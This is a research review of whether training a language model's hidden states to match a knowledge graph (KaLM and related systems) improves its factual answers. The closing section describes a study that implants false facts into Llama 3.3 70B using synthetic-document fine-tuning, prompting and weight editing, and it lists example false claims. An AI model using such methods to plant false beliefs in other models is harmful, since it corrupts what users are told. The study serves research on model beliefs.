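In *KaLM*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024) wanted to train the hidden states of a generative model directly without harming its ability to generate text. Earlier work tended either to turn the language model into a text encoder or to train it on triples written as text, with no training objective applied directly to its hidden states. Yu and colleagues doubted that the second approach made good use of the graph. They cite a 2023 study by Peng Fu and colleagues, which found that training on randomly mismatched triples worked about as well as training on correct ones for tasks such as relation classification.

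They started with Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, and later repeated the work with other models. They used two standard graphs. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and has 40,943 entities, which are word senses, and 11 relations. A typical triple is (refrigerator, hypernym, white goods), meaning that a refrigerator is a kind of white goods. FB15k-237 comes from Freebase, a database of general facts, and has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Only FB15k-237 is mostly about facts people look up, such as where a musician comes from.

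For each triple, the model reads two separate texts. One contains the description of the head followed by that of the relation, between square brackets. The other contains the description of the tail, between curly brackets. In simplified form, the texts for the refrigerator might be

[refrigerator, an appliance for keeping food cold; hypernym]

{white goods, large household appliances}

Yu and colleagues represent each text by the last-layer hidden state of its closing bracket, and call these vectors e_hr and e_t. They use the closing bracket because attention in Llama only carries information forward, so the bracket's state can draw on the whole text, unlike the state at an earlier word such as "refrigerator".

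This method computes each entity's vector from a description, whereas TransE stores a vector for each entity. The model can therefore produce a vector for an entity that was not in the training graph. The two halves also go through the same network, so each adjustment to its weights affects both.

### The contrastive loss

The training loss belongs to a family known as InfoNCE. The model processes a batch of triples together, and the tails of the other triples in the batch serve as wrong answers. If φ is the cosine similarity, the loss for one triple is

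ℓ = −log { e^((φ(e_hr, e_t) − γ)/τ) / [ e^((φ(e_hr, e_t) − γ)/τ) + Σ_i e^(φ(e_hr, e_i)/τ) ] }

e_t is the vector of the right tail, and the e_i are the vectors of the wrong tails. Apart from γ and τ, the fraction is the softmax function again, applied to similarities between texts instead of scores for tokens. It can be read as the probability of picking the right tail from the batch, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1.

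Suppose the correct tail has a similarity of 0.6 to the head and relation, and two wrong tails have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. With τ = 0.1 and no margin, the three exponentials are 403, 148 and 7. The correct tail's share of their sum is 0.72, which gives a loss of 0.33.

The margin γ makes the task harder by subtracting a fixed amount from the similarity of the correct tail. With γ = 0.1, this lowers the similarity to that of the most similar wrong tail, the correct tail's share falls to 0.49, and the loss rises to 0.72. Training therefore continues to separate the two even after the correct tail has the higher similarity before the subtraction.

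A lower temperature τ concentrates the training more on the closest wrong tails. Training pushes each wrong tail away in proportion to its share of the softmax. In the example without a margin, the tail at 0.5 receives 57% of the total push on wrong tails if τ is 1, but 95% if τ is 0.1. KaLM learns τ along with its other parameters.

Yu and colleagues also compute the loss in the opposite direction, where the model has to match a tail to the right head and relation. The contrastive loss, L_exp, is the average of the two losses.

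Batch size matters because it determines how many wrong answers the model is given at once. For Llama-2-7B on WN18RR, a batch held only 24 triples, whereas the final test ranks nearly 41,000 entities. Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that larger batches may help. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained in batches of 48, reached a Hits@10 of 0.829, while the one with 6.9 billion, trained in batches of 24, reached 0.818.

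### Alignment and uniformity

To explain what the contrastive loss does to the space of vectors, Yu and colleagues use two measures that Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2020. Let f(x) be the vector for text x, scaled to length 1. Then

alignment = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, over matching pairs x and y

uniformity = log E e^(−c‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), over random pairs x and y

E stands for the average, and α and c are positive constants. Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. Good alignment means that the two halves of a triple have similar vectors, and good uniformity means that the vectors for all texts are spread out.

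A model needs both alignment and well-spread vectors. If it gave every text the same vector, alignment would be perfect, but the entities would be indistinguishable in a search. Random vectors would be well spread out, but "refrigerator, hypernym" would be no closer to "white goods" than to anything else.

Yu and colleagues show that the contrastive loss combines the two aims. Leaving out the margin, as the number of wrong tails N grows, L_exp − log N approaches

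−(1/τ) E[f(x) · f(y)] + E[log E e^(f(u) · f(v)/τ)]

The first part is an average over matching pairs, and training lowers it by bringing the two halves of each triple closer together. The second part involves random texts u and v, and training lowers it by moving them apart. The paper also proves that the second part sets an upper limit on the average cosine similarity between different texts, so lowering it enough must also reduce that similarity.

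The proof applies to an unlimited number of wrong tails, and a batch of 24 is far from that, so the measured effect is more convincing than the proof. In Llama-2-7B, the average similarity between different Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.83 to 0.21 after training on WN18RR. These sentences were not part of the graph, so the change extended beyond the descriptions used in training.

Most of the drop occurred early in training. It was largest near the end of the network, and the average fell from about 0.5 to 0.2 at the output layer of the trained model. One would expect this, since the loss applies directly to the last layer and affects earlier layers only through it.

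### Generating the tail as text

The contrastive loss does not require the model to keep producing sensible text. It does not involve the unembedding matrix, which turns hidden states into words, and it applies only to the hidden states at two closing brackets, where the model is not writing an answer.

KaLM therefore has a second objective. The model receives the description of the head and relation with the instruction "write a tail entity that completes the triple", and has to generate the description of the tail. The loss is the usual one for language models:

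L_imp = −log P(description of the tail | instruction, head and relation)

averaged over a batch. The probability of the description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this loss falls when the model assigns more probability to each correct token in turn. The total is a weighted sum,

L = L_exp + λ L_imp

in which λ sets the weight of the text loss.

To save memory, Yu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For each weight matrix it covers, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Yu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs and trained on the WN18RR triples for 20 passes.

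This design makes KaLM harder to interpret as an experiment on hidden states. The text loss trains the model to generate the same triples as text that the contrastive loss trains it to match, so an improvement in its written answers could come from either loss. Its retrieval scores are easier to attribute, although in a separate comparison a small amount of the text loss also improved them slightly.

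### Retrieval before and after training

To find the tail of each test triple, Yu and colleagues ranked every entity in the graph by how similar its vector was to the vector for the head and relation. They did the same in reverse to find the head, and averaged the results from the two directions. The table gives their results and those of TransE and SimKGC, a 2022 method that trains two BERT encoders with a similar contrastive loss.

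| Method | WN18RR mean rank | WN18RR Hits@1 | WN18RR Hits@10 | FB15k-237 mean rank | FB15k-237 Hits@1 | FB15k-237 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 2,300 | 0.043 | 0.532 | 323 | 0.198 | 0.441 |
| SimKGC | – | 0.587 | 0.817 | – | 0.246 | 0.510 |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained on the graph | 15,969 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 5,359 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Llama-2-7B with KaLM | 19 | 0.409 | 0.851 | 114 | 0.204 | 0.502 |
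| Mistral-7B with KaLM | 20 | 0.484 | 0.869 | 116 | 0.225 | 0.518 |

On WN18RR, the right entity's average rank improved from 15,969 with the original Llama to 19, and its chance of being in the top ten rose from 2% to 85%.

Compared with the other methods, KaLM is better at ranking the right entity near the top of the list than at ranking it first. SimKGC ranked the right entity first for 59% of the WN18RR queries, compared with 41% for Llama with KaLM. Yu and colleagues attribute this to SimKGC's larger batches and its use of neighbouring entities to reorder the results. On FB15k-237, KaLM's Hits@10 of 0.502 is below the 0.533 of RotatE, a successor to TransE that also uses no text. The relation descriptions in this graph may partly explain the result, since many are labels such as "/music/artist/origin", which contain little information for a language model to use.

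Before this training, Llama ranked the WN18RR entities somewhat better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. A random ordering would have a mean rank of about 20,472 and a Hits@10 of 0.0002. A model that lacked these facts would score this poorly, but so would one that had them in a form that cosine similarity can't detect, so the scores don't show that Llama knew almost none of them.

There is good reason to expect the latter. Meta trained the original Llama so that the last hidden state at each position predicts the next token, not so that a question and its answer have similar vectors. The state at the end of "refrigerator, hypernym" therefore reflects what might come after a closing bracket, and so does the state at the end of the text about white goods. Two texts can have similar continuations without being halves of the same triple.

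The high average similarity of 0.83 comes from the same problem, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If every right answer had a similarity of 0.84 and every wrong one 0.83, Hits@1 would be perfect. The small differences between the vectors must also have had little to do with which entity completed the triple.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment with Llama-2-13B, a larger version of the same model. In *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) gave it queries from WN18RR and FB15k-237 as text, with 100 candidate answers for each, and had it write ten answers. With no training on the graphs, it scored well when the entities had their real names and much worse when other names replaced them, so it must have held some knowledge of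 the real entities. This shows that a model of this family can hold relevant knowledge without training that makes its hidden states suitable for search. It doesn't show how many of the facts Llama-2-7B had learned, because Llama-2-13B is larger and had a shorter list of candidates.

### Recalling known facts or inferring new ones

The test triples are missing from the training graph, so KaLM can't have memorised them during its training on triples. A high score doesn't necessarily show that the model has learned to infer new links from old ones, because the same facts may have been in its pretraining text, or the answer may have been in a description.

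Sakai and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate these possibilities. They changed the names in the graphs but kept all the links. In one version, they shuffled the entity names, so that "Basel" might become "Tokyo" everywhere, including in the descriptions. In another, they replaced each name with a random string of letters. TransE doesn't use text, so its score would not change, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about Basel during pretraining.

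In other versions, they assigned the descriptions to the wrong entities or turned them into random strings too. They tested four methods, including SimKGC, and trained each both from pretrained weights and from random weights, which contain nothing learned from earlier text.

Pretraining helped every method when the graphs kept their original names, and scores fell when the names changed. When the descriptions were also unusable, models with random weights generally did at least as well as pretrained ones. Sakai and colleagues infer that much of pretraining's remaining benefit on the renamed graphs came from a general ability to read the descriptions.

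The clearest sign that SimKGC used facts learned in pretraining came from Wikidata5m, a graph of about 4.6 million entities introduced in the KEPLER paper. On this graph, pretrained weights gave the model a large advantage only when both the names and the descriptions were intact.

Some of the success had simpler explanations. In about 15% of the WN18RR test cases, the answer appears in the description of the entity in the query, so a model could copy it. Changing the names of the relations made little difference to the scores, and more than half of the entities in WN18RR have only one type of relation. A model can therefore often find the right entity without using the relation in the query.

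The models could also learn something from the pattern of links alone. When all the text consisted of random strings, one method still had a Hits@10 of 0.426 on WN18RR, well above chance but below TransE's 0.532. Sakai and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives models some ability to infer links, but that most of their advantage comes from the text about entities and relations.

They did not test KaLM, which appeared a year later. KaLM resembles SimKGC, which also encodes two texts and uses a contrastive loss, so the same concerns probably apply. Remembered facts make the test misleading for anyone who wants to complete a graph with facts that nobody has recorded. They are still of interest to people who study language models, because they suggest that alignment can make existing knowledge easier to find by vector search. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of KaLM's improvement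 comes from remembered facts.

### Graph vectors as extra input

ERNIE's approach of feeding vectors from a graph into the language model is still used with generative models. *SLiNT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Llama-2-7B. A separate graph model, such as TransE or SimKGC, first ranks all the entities and passes on the top 20. The prompt contains the query, a description of the known entity, some related triples and the names of the 20 candidates. It also contains placeholder tokens, whose input vectors SLiNT replaces with vectors from the graph model. Llama then processes these along with the ordinary tokens and writes an answer.

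Before inserting a vector, SLiNT combines it with those of its five nearest neighbours to help with entities that have few links. Its contrastive loss applies to the vectors from the graph, not to Llama's hidden states. SLiNT trains Llama with LoRA, which KaLM also uses. Llama's hidden states change because it receives different inputs and learns to write the right entity, but no part of the loss requires them to resemble the graph.

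With SimKGC as the graph model on WN18RR, SLiNT raised Hits@1 from 0.595 to 0.626, but Hits@10 only from 0.802 to 0.805. With CoLE as the graph model on FB15k-237, it raised Hits@1 from 0.294 to 0.368 and Hits@10 from 0.572 to 0.591. Llama therefore helped mainly by choosing better among entities that the graph model had already ranked highly.

Much of this gain did not depend on SLiNT's additions. DIFT, a 2024 method with the same two stages, had already reached a Hits@1 of 0.616 with SimKGC on WN18RR. Yang and colleagues also tested SLiNT without the component that inserts graph vectors. With CoLE, Hits@1 fell from 0.578 to 0.567 on WN18RR and from 0.368 to 0.352 on FB15k-237, so the inserted vectors helped only a little.

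Unlike KaLM's retrieval scores, these results depend on what the model writes. But Llama receives the names of 20 likely answers, which include the right one for most queries, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would give the same answer without the list.

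## Does matching a knowledge graph change what the model states as fact?

KaLM's contrastive loss depends only on the angles between hidden states, so training can greatly improve retrieval, as it did on WN18RR, without making the model state more facts correctly.

### Why the answers need not change

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. After reading a question about the capital of France, the model has the hidden state (1, 0). Its vectors for the candidate answers are (0.96, 0.28) for Paris and (0.28, 0.96) for Rome. All three vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarities equal their dot products. The hidden state's similarity is 0.96 to Paris and 0.28 to Rome, so Paris is the closer match.

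If the unembedding matrix has the row (0, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for Rome, the logits are 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome, and the model outputs "Rome" with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73. We now rotate the three hidden states by 90 degrees, which turns every (x, y) into (−y, x), and leave the matrix unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Paris | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
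| Rome | (0.28, 0.96) | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| Similarity of question to Paris and Rome | 0.96, 0.28 | 0.96, 0.28 |
| Logits of Paris and Rome | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Most probable answer | Rome (0.73) | Paris (0.73) |

The rotation corrects the answer, and rotating the states back would make the answer wrong again, but neither rotation affects retrieval.

The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, so for a question q and an entity e

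(Rq) · (Re) = qᵀRᵀRe = q · e

Applying the same rotation R to every hidden state q preserves the states' lengths and all the cosines between them, but changes the logits from Wq to WRq. The contrastive loss depends on the hidden states only through their cosines, so it doesn't change. With 4,096 numbers per state, there are about 8.4 million independent ways to rotate (4,096 × 4,095 / 2). A model could therefore reach the lowest possible contrastive loss and give better answers, worse answers or the same ones.

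The example is simpler than KaLM, which doesn't use the same hidden state for retrieval and for writing an answer.

### Why they may change anyway

Training starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in small steps, so the new hidden states may stay close to what the unembedding matrix can use. *Text2Token* (2025) describes supporting evidence from Nie and colleagues, who took language models that contrastive training had turned into text encoders and reattached the original unembedding matrix, which had played no part in that training. The encoders' vectors still mapped to key words of the input text.

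This suggests a way for alignment to reach the outputs. KaLM's loss pulls the state after "refrigerator, hypernym" towards the state after the description of white goods. For any token with row w in the unembedding matrix, the two logits can differ by at most

|w · e_hr − w · e_t| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e_hr − e_t‖

so if the two states came to coincide, the model would make the same predictions after both texts. If the description of white goods maps to words such as "appliances", the text about the refrigerator should then map to them as well. (Cosine similarity ignores length, so this also requires the two states to have similar lengths.) But these are predictions at a closing bracket. It is a further step to an improved answer to "What kind of thing is a refrigerator?".

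That step is possible because the same weights process both texts. Let p be the probability of the right answer to some question. If one training step with learning rate η follows the contrastive loss, then to a first approximation

change in log p = −η ∇log p · ∇L_exp

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Suppose there are two weights, the slopes of the loss are (2, −1) and η is 0.1. The step changes the weights by (−0.2, 0.1). If the slopes of log p are (1, 3) for the question about France, log p rises by 0.1 and "Paris" becomes about 11% more likely. If they are (3, 1) for the question about Australia, log p falls by 0.5 and "Canberra" becomes 39% less likely. Nothing in the contrastive loss determines which of these happens.

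By contrast, a small enough gradient descent step on the text loss makes the correct descriptions in the batch more probable on average, though it doesn't guarantee an improvement on facts outside the training set.

### What KaLM's two objectives did

Yu and colleagues tested KaLM's written answers on four tasks based on the knowledge graph. The model had to write the missing tail of a triple, write the missing head, choose the relation from a list, or judge whether a triple was correct. Each prompt began with a few worked examples. Across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, training improved accuracy by an average of 14.1% for tails, 12.7% for judging triples, 8.6% for relations and 6.9% for heads. These figures are probably percentage points. Llama-3-8B gained the most, 11.1% on average, and Llama-2-7B gained the least, 9.6%.

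Writing tails improved most, as expected, since the text loss trains the model to do this. Neither objective trains the model to name a relation or judge a triple, so those gains must come from something more general, such as a better grasp of the graph or of the instructions. The original Llama often gave wrong answers by picking keywords out of the prompt. A model that stops doing this will get more questions right even if it has learned no new facts and can't recall more of the facts it had already learned.

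Yu and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the model's general abilities. Its score on the MMLU exam questions remained competitive, and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose slightly. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among five tokens, so lower is better.

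The most useful evidence on the separate objectives comes from an appendix, where Yu and colleagues varied the text-loss weight λ and the number of passes through the training data. These were earlier runs of Llama-2-7B on WN18RR, so the scores differ a little from KaLM's main results.

| Weight of text loss (λ) | Passes | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alignment only) | 10 | 0.355 | 0.815 | 6.42 |
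| 0.01 | 10 | 0.352 | 0.818 | 4.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.359 | 0.825 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.336 | 0.806 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.402 | 0.848 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.427 | 0.854 | 5.00 |

Alignment alone produced nearly all of the improvement in retrieval, but it made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The typical probability of the correct next token (the inverse of the perplexity) was 15.6% with alignment alone, compared with about 20% when the text loss had any weight. So training hidden states to match a graph does change the outputs, but the change Yu and colleagues measured was harmful.

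A text loss with a weight of only 0.01 was enough to prevent this. Perplexity fell from 6.42 to 4.96, and retrieval stayed almost the same. This would be expected if many settings of the model's parameters give similar cosines but different text. The contrastive loss doesn't favor any of these settings over the others, so even a weak second objective can determine which one training reaches. The experiment doesn't show that the hidden states had literally rotated.

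The last two rows show the opposite pattern, with Hits@1 rising from 0.359 to 0.427 between 10 and 30 passes while perplexity hardly changed. Retrieval can therefore improve a good deal with little effect on how well the model predicts text in general.

Perplexity, however, averages over every token, and most of the words in an encyclopedia article are not answers to factual questions. The alignment-only model could therefore have had worse perplexity and still stated more facts correctly. Yu and colleagues did not report that model's answers to the graph questions, and they did not train a model on the text loss alone. So we can't tell from their results how much of the 14.1% gain on tails, or of any other gain, came from matching hidden states to the graph.

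### Supplying graph vectors with the question

Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, use the word "alignment" in a different sense. Their system, ALIGNed-LLM, supplies a vector from the graph along with each question. A small network converts the TransE vector X_e of the entity in the question into one that the language model can take as input, in the simplest case by computing

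H_e = W_e X_e + b_e

The model processes H_e together with the question's tokens and generates an answer. Training first adjusts this small network, then adjusts it together with part of the language model.

Matching a knowledge graph is meant to help the model tell similar entities apart. Nishat and colleagues give the example of a central bank that needs to know who ultimately controls a company. A model they had trained on the ownership records as text confused "BetaCorp" with "Beta Corp Spa" and named the wrong controller. Such names share most of their tokens, but their vectors in the graph can be far apart.

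The comparison is fairer than KaLM's because the baseline models trained on the same questions and answers and lacked only the vectors. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, first without the vectors and then with them.

| Model | Wikidata | YAGO | Company ownership | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 65.7 → 66.4 | 29.6 → 31.3 | 64.8 → 71.3 | 57.6 → 63.0 |
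| Mistral-7B | 22.1 → 60.5 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 38.0 → 48.8 | 55.2 → 56.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 53.9 → 65.2 | 25.3 → 30.1 | 76.6 → 90.1 | 38.9 → 40.2 |

The Wikidata and YAGO questions come directly from triples in general-purpose graphs, the ownership questions come from the central bank's own graph, and Mintaka includes harder questions that involve counting or comparing. Scores rose in all 12 cases, but the gains varied a lot. Vicuna's improvement on Wikidata was about four questions out of 633. The largest gain, 38.4 points for Mistral, probably reflects a weak baseline. Without the vectors, Mistral got none of the YAGO questions exactly right, while TinyLlama, with less than a sixth of the parameters, got a quarter of them. A problem in Mistral's training, or in the form of its answers, is a more likely explanation than such a large gap in knowledge.

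These results are good evidence that information from a graph can make a model's answers more accurate, but not that the model became better at recalling what it had stored. The TransE vector for France helps to locate Paris, so a model that receives it may be getting the answer from its input, much as it would from a document in the prompt. Each question also comes with the entity already identified, unlike an ordinary user's question.

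In *KnowLA*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the content of the vectors matters by replacing them with random ones. Their system adds TransE vectors for the entities mentioned in a question to the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, near the end of the network. They trained it together with LoRA on general instructions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 56.9% with LoRA alone, 57.5% with random vectors and between 57.9% and 58.4% with graph vectors, depending on the graph. So more than a third of the best gain of 1.5 points came without information from a graph. A larger LoRA with no vectors also reached 57.9%. On a second test, about social situations, random vectors gave no gain over LoRA alone, and the best graph vectors gave a gain of 0.6 points.

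Luo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the vectors can help a model recall facts that the graph doesn't contain. They asked who features on a Puff Daddy song, where the reference answer was the rapper Mase. The model with LoRA alone named Faith Evans and the group 112. With vectors from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, it named Faith Evans and Mase. If ConceptNet doesn't contain this fact, the model must already have had some trace of it. But this is a single example that the researchers selected, and a different set of vectors could have changed the answer by luck. A strict grader like SimpleQA's would probably reject the new answer because it still includes Faith Evans. Luo and colleagues used a looser rule, which accepts an answer if one of its noun phrases is similar enough to the reference.

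### Results on TruthfulQA

*Beyond Textual Context* (2025) reports TruthfulQA results for a related system that retrieves part of a graph for each question, encodes it with a separate model and feeds the vectors to the language model. Zhang, Duan and colleagues scored the answers by how many words overlapped with the reference answers. On one measure, ROUGE-1, the original Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.194. It scored 0.508 after fine-tuning without a graph, 0.552 after fine-tuning with the graph as text and 0.559 with the graph as vectors.

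Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and using vectors instead of text added less than 0.01. More seriously, word overlap doesn't measure truth. Suppose the reference answer is "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis". The false answer "Cracking your knuckles does cause arthritis" contains six of the reference's seven words and no others, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.92 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The true answer "No, that is a myth" scores 0. Fine-tuning can raise the score considerably by teaching the model to write in the style of the reference answers, so these figures are weak evidence that the model became more truthful in the sense that Lin and colleagues defined.

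### Training with the wrong triples

If a model improves because the facts added to it are correct, then replacing them with incorrect or irrelevant ones should remove the improvement. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on five systems that combine a BERT-like model with a knowledge graph, including ERNIE and KnowBERT. Each system adds vectors or triples from the graph for the entities in a sentence. The researchers replaced these with random ones from the same graph during both fine-tuning and testing. In some runs they added random noise instead.

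Across 12 datasets, replacing the right entities with random ones or noise usually made little difference. When ERNIE had to identify the types of entities in a sentence, its F1 score was 75.3 with the right entities and 75.4 with random ones. With noise it scored 75.1, still better than plain BERT's 73.6. LUKE, a system for tasks such as answering questions about a passage, scored 92.3 with the right entities and 92.4 with random ones. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

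To see why, they gave a trained ERNIE model the same sentences twice, once with the right entities and once with random ones, and compared the hidden states at the special token that the classifier uses. The cosine similarity was generally above 0.98. On TACRED, which tests how well models identify relations, the prediction was the same in more than 99.6% of cases. In these experiments, the added knowledge had little effect on the relevant hidden states or the outputs.

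Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the systems beat plain BERT because any added vectors, right or wrong, act as noise that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. In one test, the gap between training and validation loss shrank with all three kinds of addition. Some of the systems may also have benefited from correct entities during pretraining, which the experiments did not change.

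The main exception is FewRel, where the task is to name the relation between two marked entities. ERNIE scored 87.9 with the right entities and 85.6 with random ones. Fu and colleagues point out that the relations in FewRel are also in Wikidata. Subtracting one entity's TransE vector from the other's therefore approximates the relation, which is the answer. Correct graph information helped most where it practically contained the answer, and the same may be true of ALIGNed-LLM.

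Adding only a short text about each entity's type, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal", also worked better when the text was correct, beating random additions by 3.9 points on FewRel. In a similar test, ChatGPT gave 46 correct answers out of 50 with these additions and 44 without them, a difference too small to mean much.

These results don't transfer directly to KaLM. The models were relatives of BERT, and the tasks were to label words, classify sentences or find answers in a passage, not to state facts from memory. Random triples would also surely ruin KaLM's retrieval, since training a model to match refrigerators with random entities would not teach it to rank white goods highly. But the experiments show that a system can improve on its tasks after training on a graph without using the facts in it. An improvement in KaLM's answers could have a similar explanation, and Yu and colleagues did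 not run the control that would rule it out.

### From one vector test to another

Even at the level of representations, learning to separate true statements from false ones may not help much elsewhere. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, studied this with statements from 163 ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes in a field and how they relate. A language model wrote about 171,000 groups of three sentences. In each group, one sentence states a fact (for example, that an online gaming account is a subclass of an online account), another paraphrases it, and the third is similar but false (that it is a subclass of an agent). A text encoder passes if its vector for the fact is closer to the paraphrase's vector than to the false sentence's.

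Guessing would give 50%, and the best of more than 20 existing encoders managed 73.9%. Babaei Giglou and colleagues then trained an encoder called MPNet with a margin loss like that of TransE:

L = max(0, cos(fact, falsehood) − cos(fact, paraphrase) + 0.3)

Its accuracy on ontologies almost entirely absent from training rose from 63.6% to 98.5%. A version that measures distances in a curved space, which suits tree-like hierarchies, reached 98.9%.

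Next, they applied the trained encoders to practical tasks, such as finding the parent of each class in an ontology. Training with the ordinary margin loss made MPNet worse at this on all five ontologies. On the Gene Ontology, the share of correct links in its top ten fell from 18.3% to 11.5%. The curved version also did worse on the Gene Ontology, at 16.6%, but improved slightly on the other four. When the task was to find the same class in two different ontologies, the curved version ranked the right class first more often in all four tests, by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

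A third loss, adapted from a method for training models on preferences, raised accuracy on the three-sentence test to 87.6% but made MPNet worse on all nine practical tests. Babaei Giglou and colleagues think the encoders probably learned to recognise how the false sentences differed from the true ones, not the structure of the ontologies. One language model wrote all of the false sentences from the same instructions, so they may well have shared patterns.

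None of these encoders generates text, so the study can't show how alignment affects a model's answers. It does point to a possible weakness in KaLM, whose contrastive loss also compares true pairs with a limited number of false ones. A model might reduce that loss by learning, for example, that the tail for an appliance is usually another household object. Ranking the right entity among 41,000 is harder with such shortcuts, which is a reason to take KaLM's retrieval scores more seriously than the 98.9%. But if training on one kind of vector comparison can harm another, we can't assume it will improve written answers.

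### An experiment that would separate the effects

There appears to be no published study that trains only the hidden states of a generative model to match a knowledge graph and then grades the model's free-form answers, on TruthfulQA or any other open set of questions, though one may exist in a literature this large. The experiment wouldn't be complicated.

The experiment would start from one pretrained model and compare no training on the graph, the contrastive loss alone, the text loss alone, and both losses together. Each of the three treatments that involve training would have a second version with shuffled triples, making seven models in all. The best way to shuffle is to exchange tails within a relation, so that France might get Canberra as its capital and Australia might get Paris. The model would then see the same names, descriptions and kinds of answer, and only the facts would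 be wrong.

The researchers would give each model two tests on facts absent from the training triples. In the first, the model would retrieve each answer from a fixed list of candidates. In the second, it would answer plain questions without the list, graph vectors or supporting text, and the researchers would grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These questions should be worded differently from the text used for the text loss, so that a model can't score higher just because it has practised the format.

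The following scores are invented, but they show how to interpret the results. Each is a percentage of free answers graded correct.

| Training | Correct triples | Shuffled triples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – |
| Alignment only | 41 | 40 |
| Text only | 50 | 44 |
| Both | 54 | 48 |

Here alignment adds only one point on its own but four points on top of the text loss. It also adds four points when the triples are shuffled, so the gain must come from something other than the facts in the graph, such as better-spread vectors. If the score for both objectives with shuffled triples had been 44, the gain would have depended on the facts being correct.

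Two precautions would make the results easier to interpret. Alignment alone raised KaLM's perplexity, so a poor score for that model could simply mean that it had become worse at writing. To guard against this, all the trained models should also train on the same ordinary text, chosen to exclude the facts in the test. Shuffled triples might teach the model falsehoods, which would make correct triples look more helpful than they are. Comparing every score with that of the untrained model would help to reveal this.

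It would also help to sort the test facts in advance by whether the original model had encoded them, for instance with Calderon and colleagues' test. Alignment might help a model recall a fact it already had, but a gain on facts it never learned would have to come from inference or better guessing.

The test would need to be large. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.6 points. Comparing alignment's benefit with correct triples to its benefit with shuffled triples involves four scores, which doubles the error to about 3.2 points if the scores vary independently. Asking every model the same questions would reduce this error, but detecting an effect of one or two points would still require several thousand questions, as well as repeated training runs to show that the effect wasn't due to chance in a single run.

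## Does training on text change the representations as well as the answers?

KaLM's contrastive loss trains hidden states directly, which may or may not change the model's answers. Most training instead teaches a model to produce certain text, and its hidden states change as a side effect. The logits are Wh, where W is the unembedding matrix and h is the final hidden state, so if training leaves W unchanged, the model can give a new answer only if h changes. But a small change near the end of the network would be enough. A model could learn to answer "450°F" when asked how hot an oven should be for a cake, while its earlier hidden states still resembled those for a false statement.

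### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for this by training models on 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were technical falsehoods that only a specialist would notice, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented news from just before or after the end of the model's pretraining data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025.

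Their method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. It then lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues combined 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text, usually with one false fact per model. They put a short tag in front of each synthetic document. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

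The researchers compared this training with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to make the model treat the fact as true, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to particular weights to replace the object linked to a subject, for example changing 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so they broke the description of the false world into many small edits.

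### Using the fact and defending it

A model could learn to repeat "450°F" without using this temperature in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

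Models trained on the documents and prompted models both generally used the false fact in these tasks, though less so for the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of the fact and not the others. The results for news from after the end of pretraining are less informative, because the original model often already favoured the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, which were easy to disbelieve.

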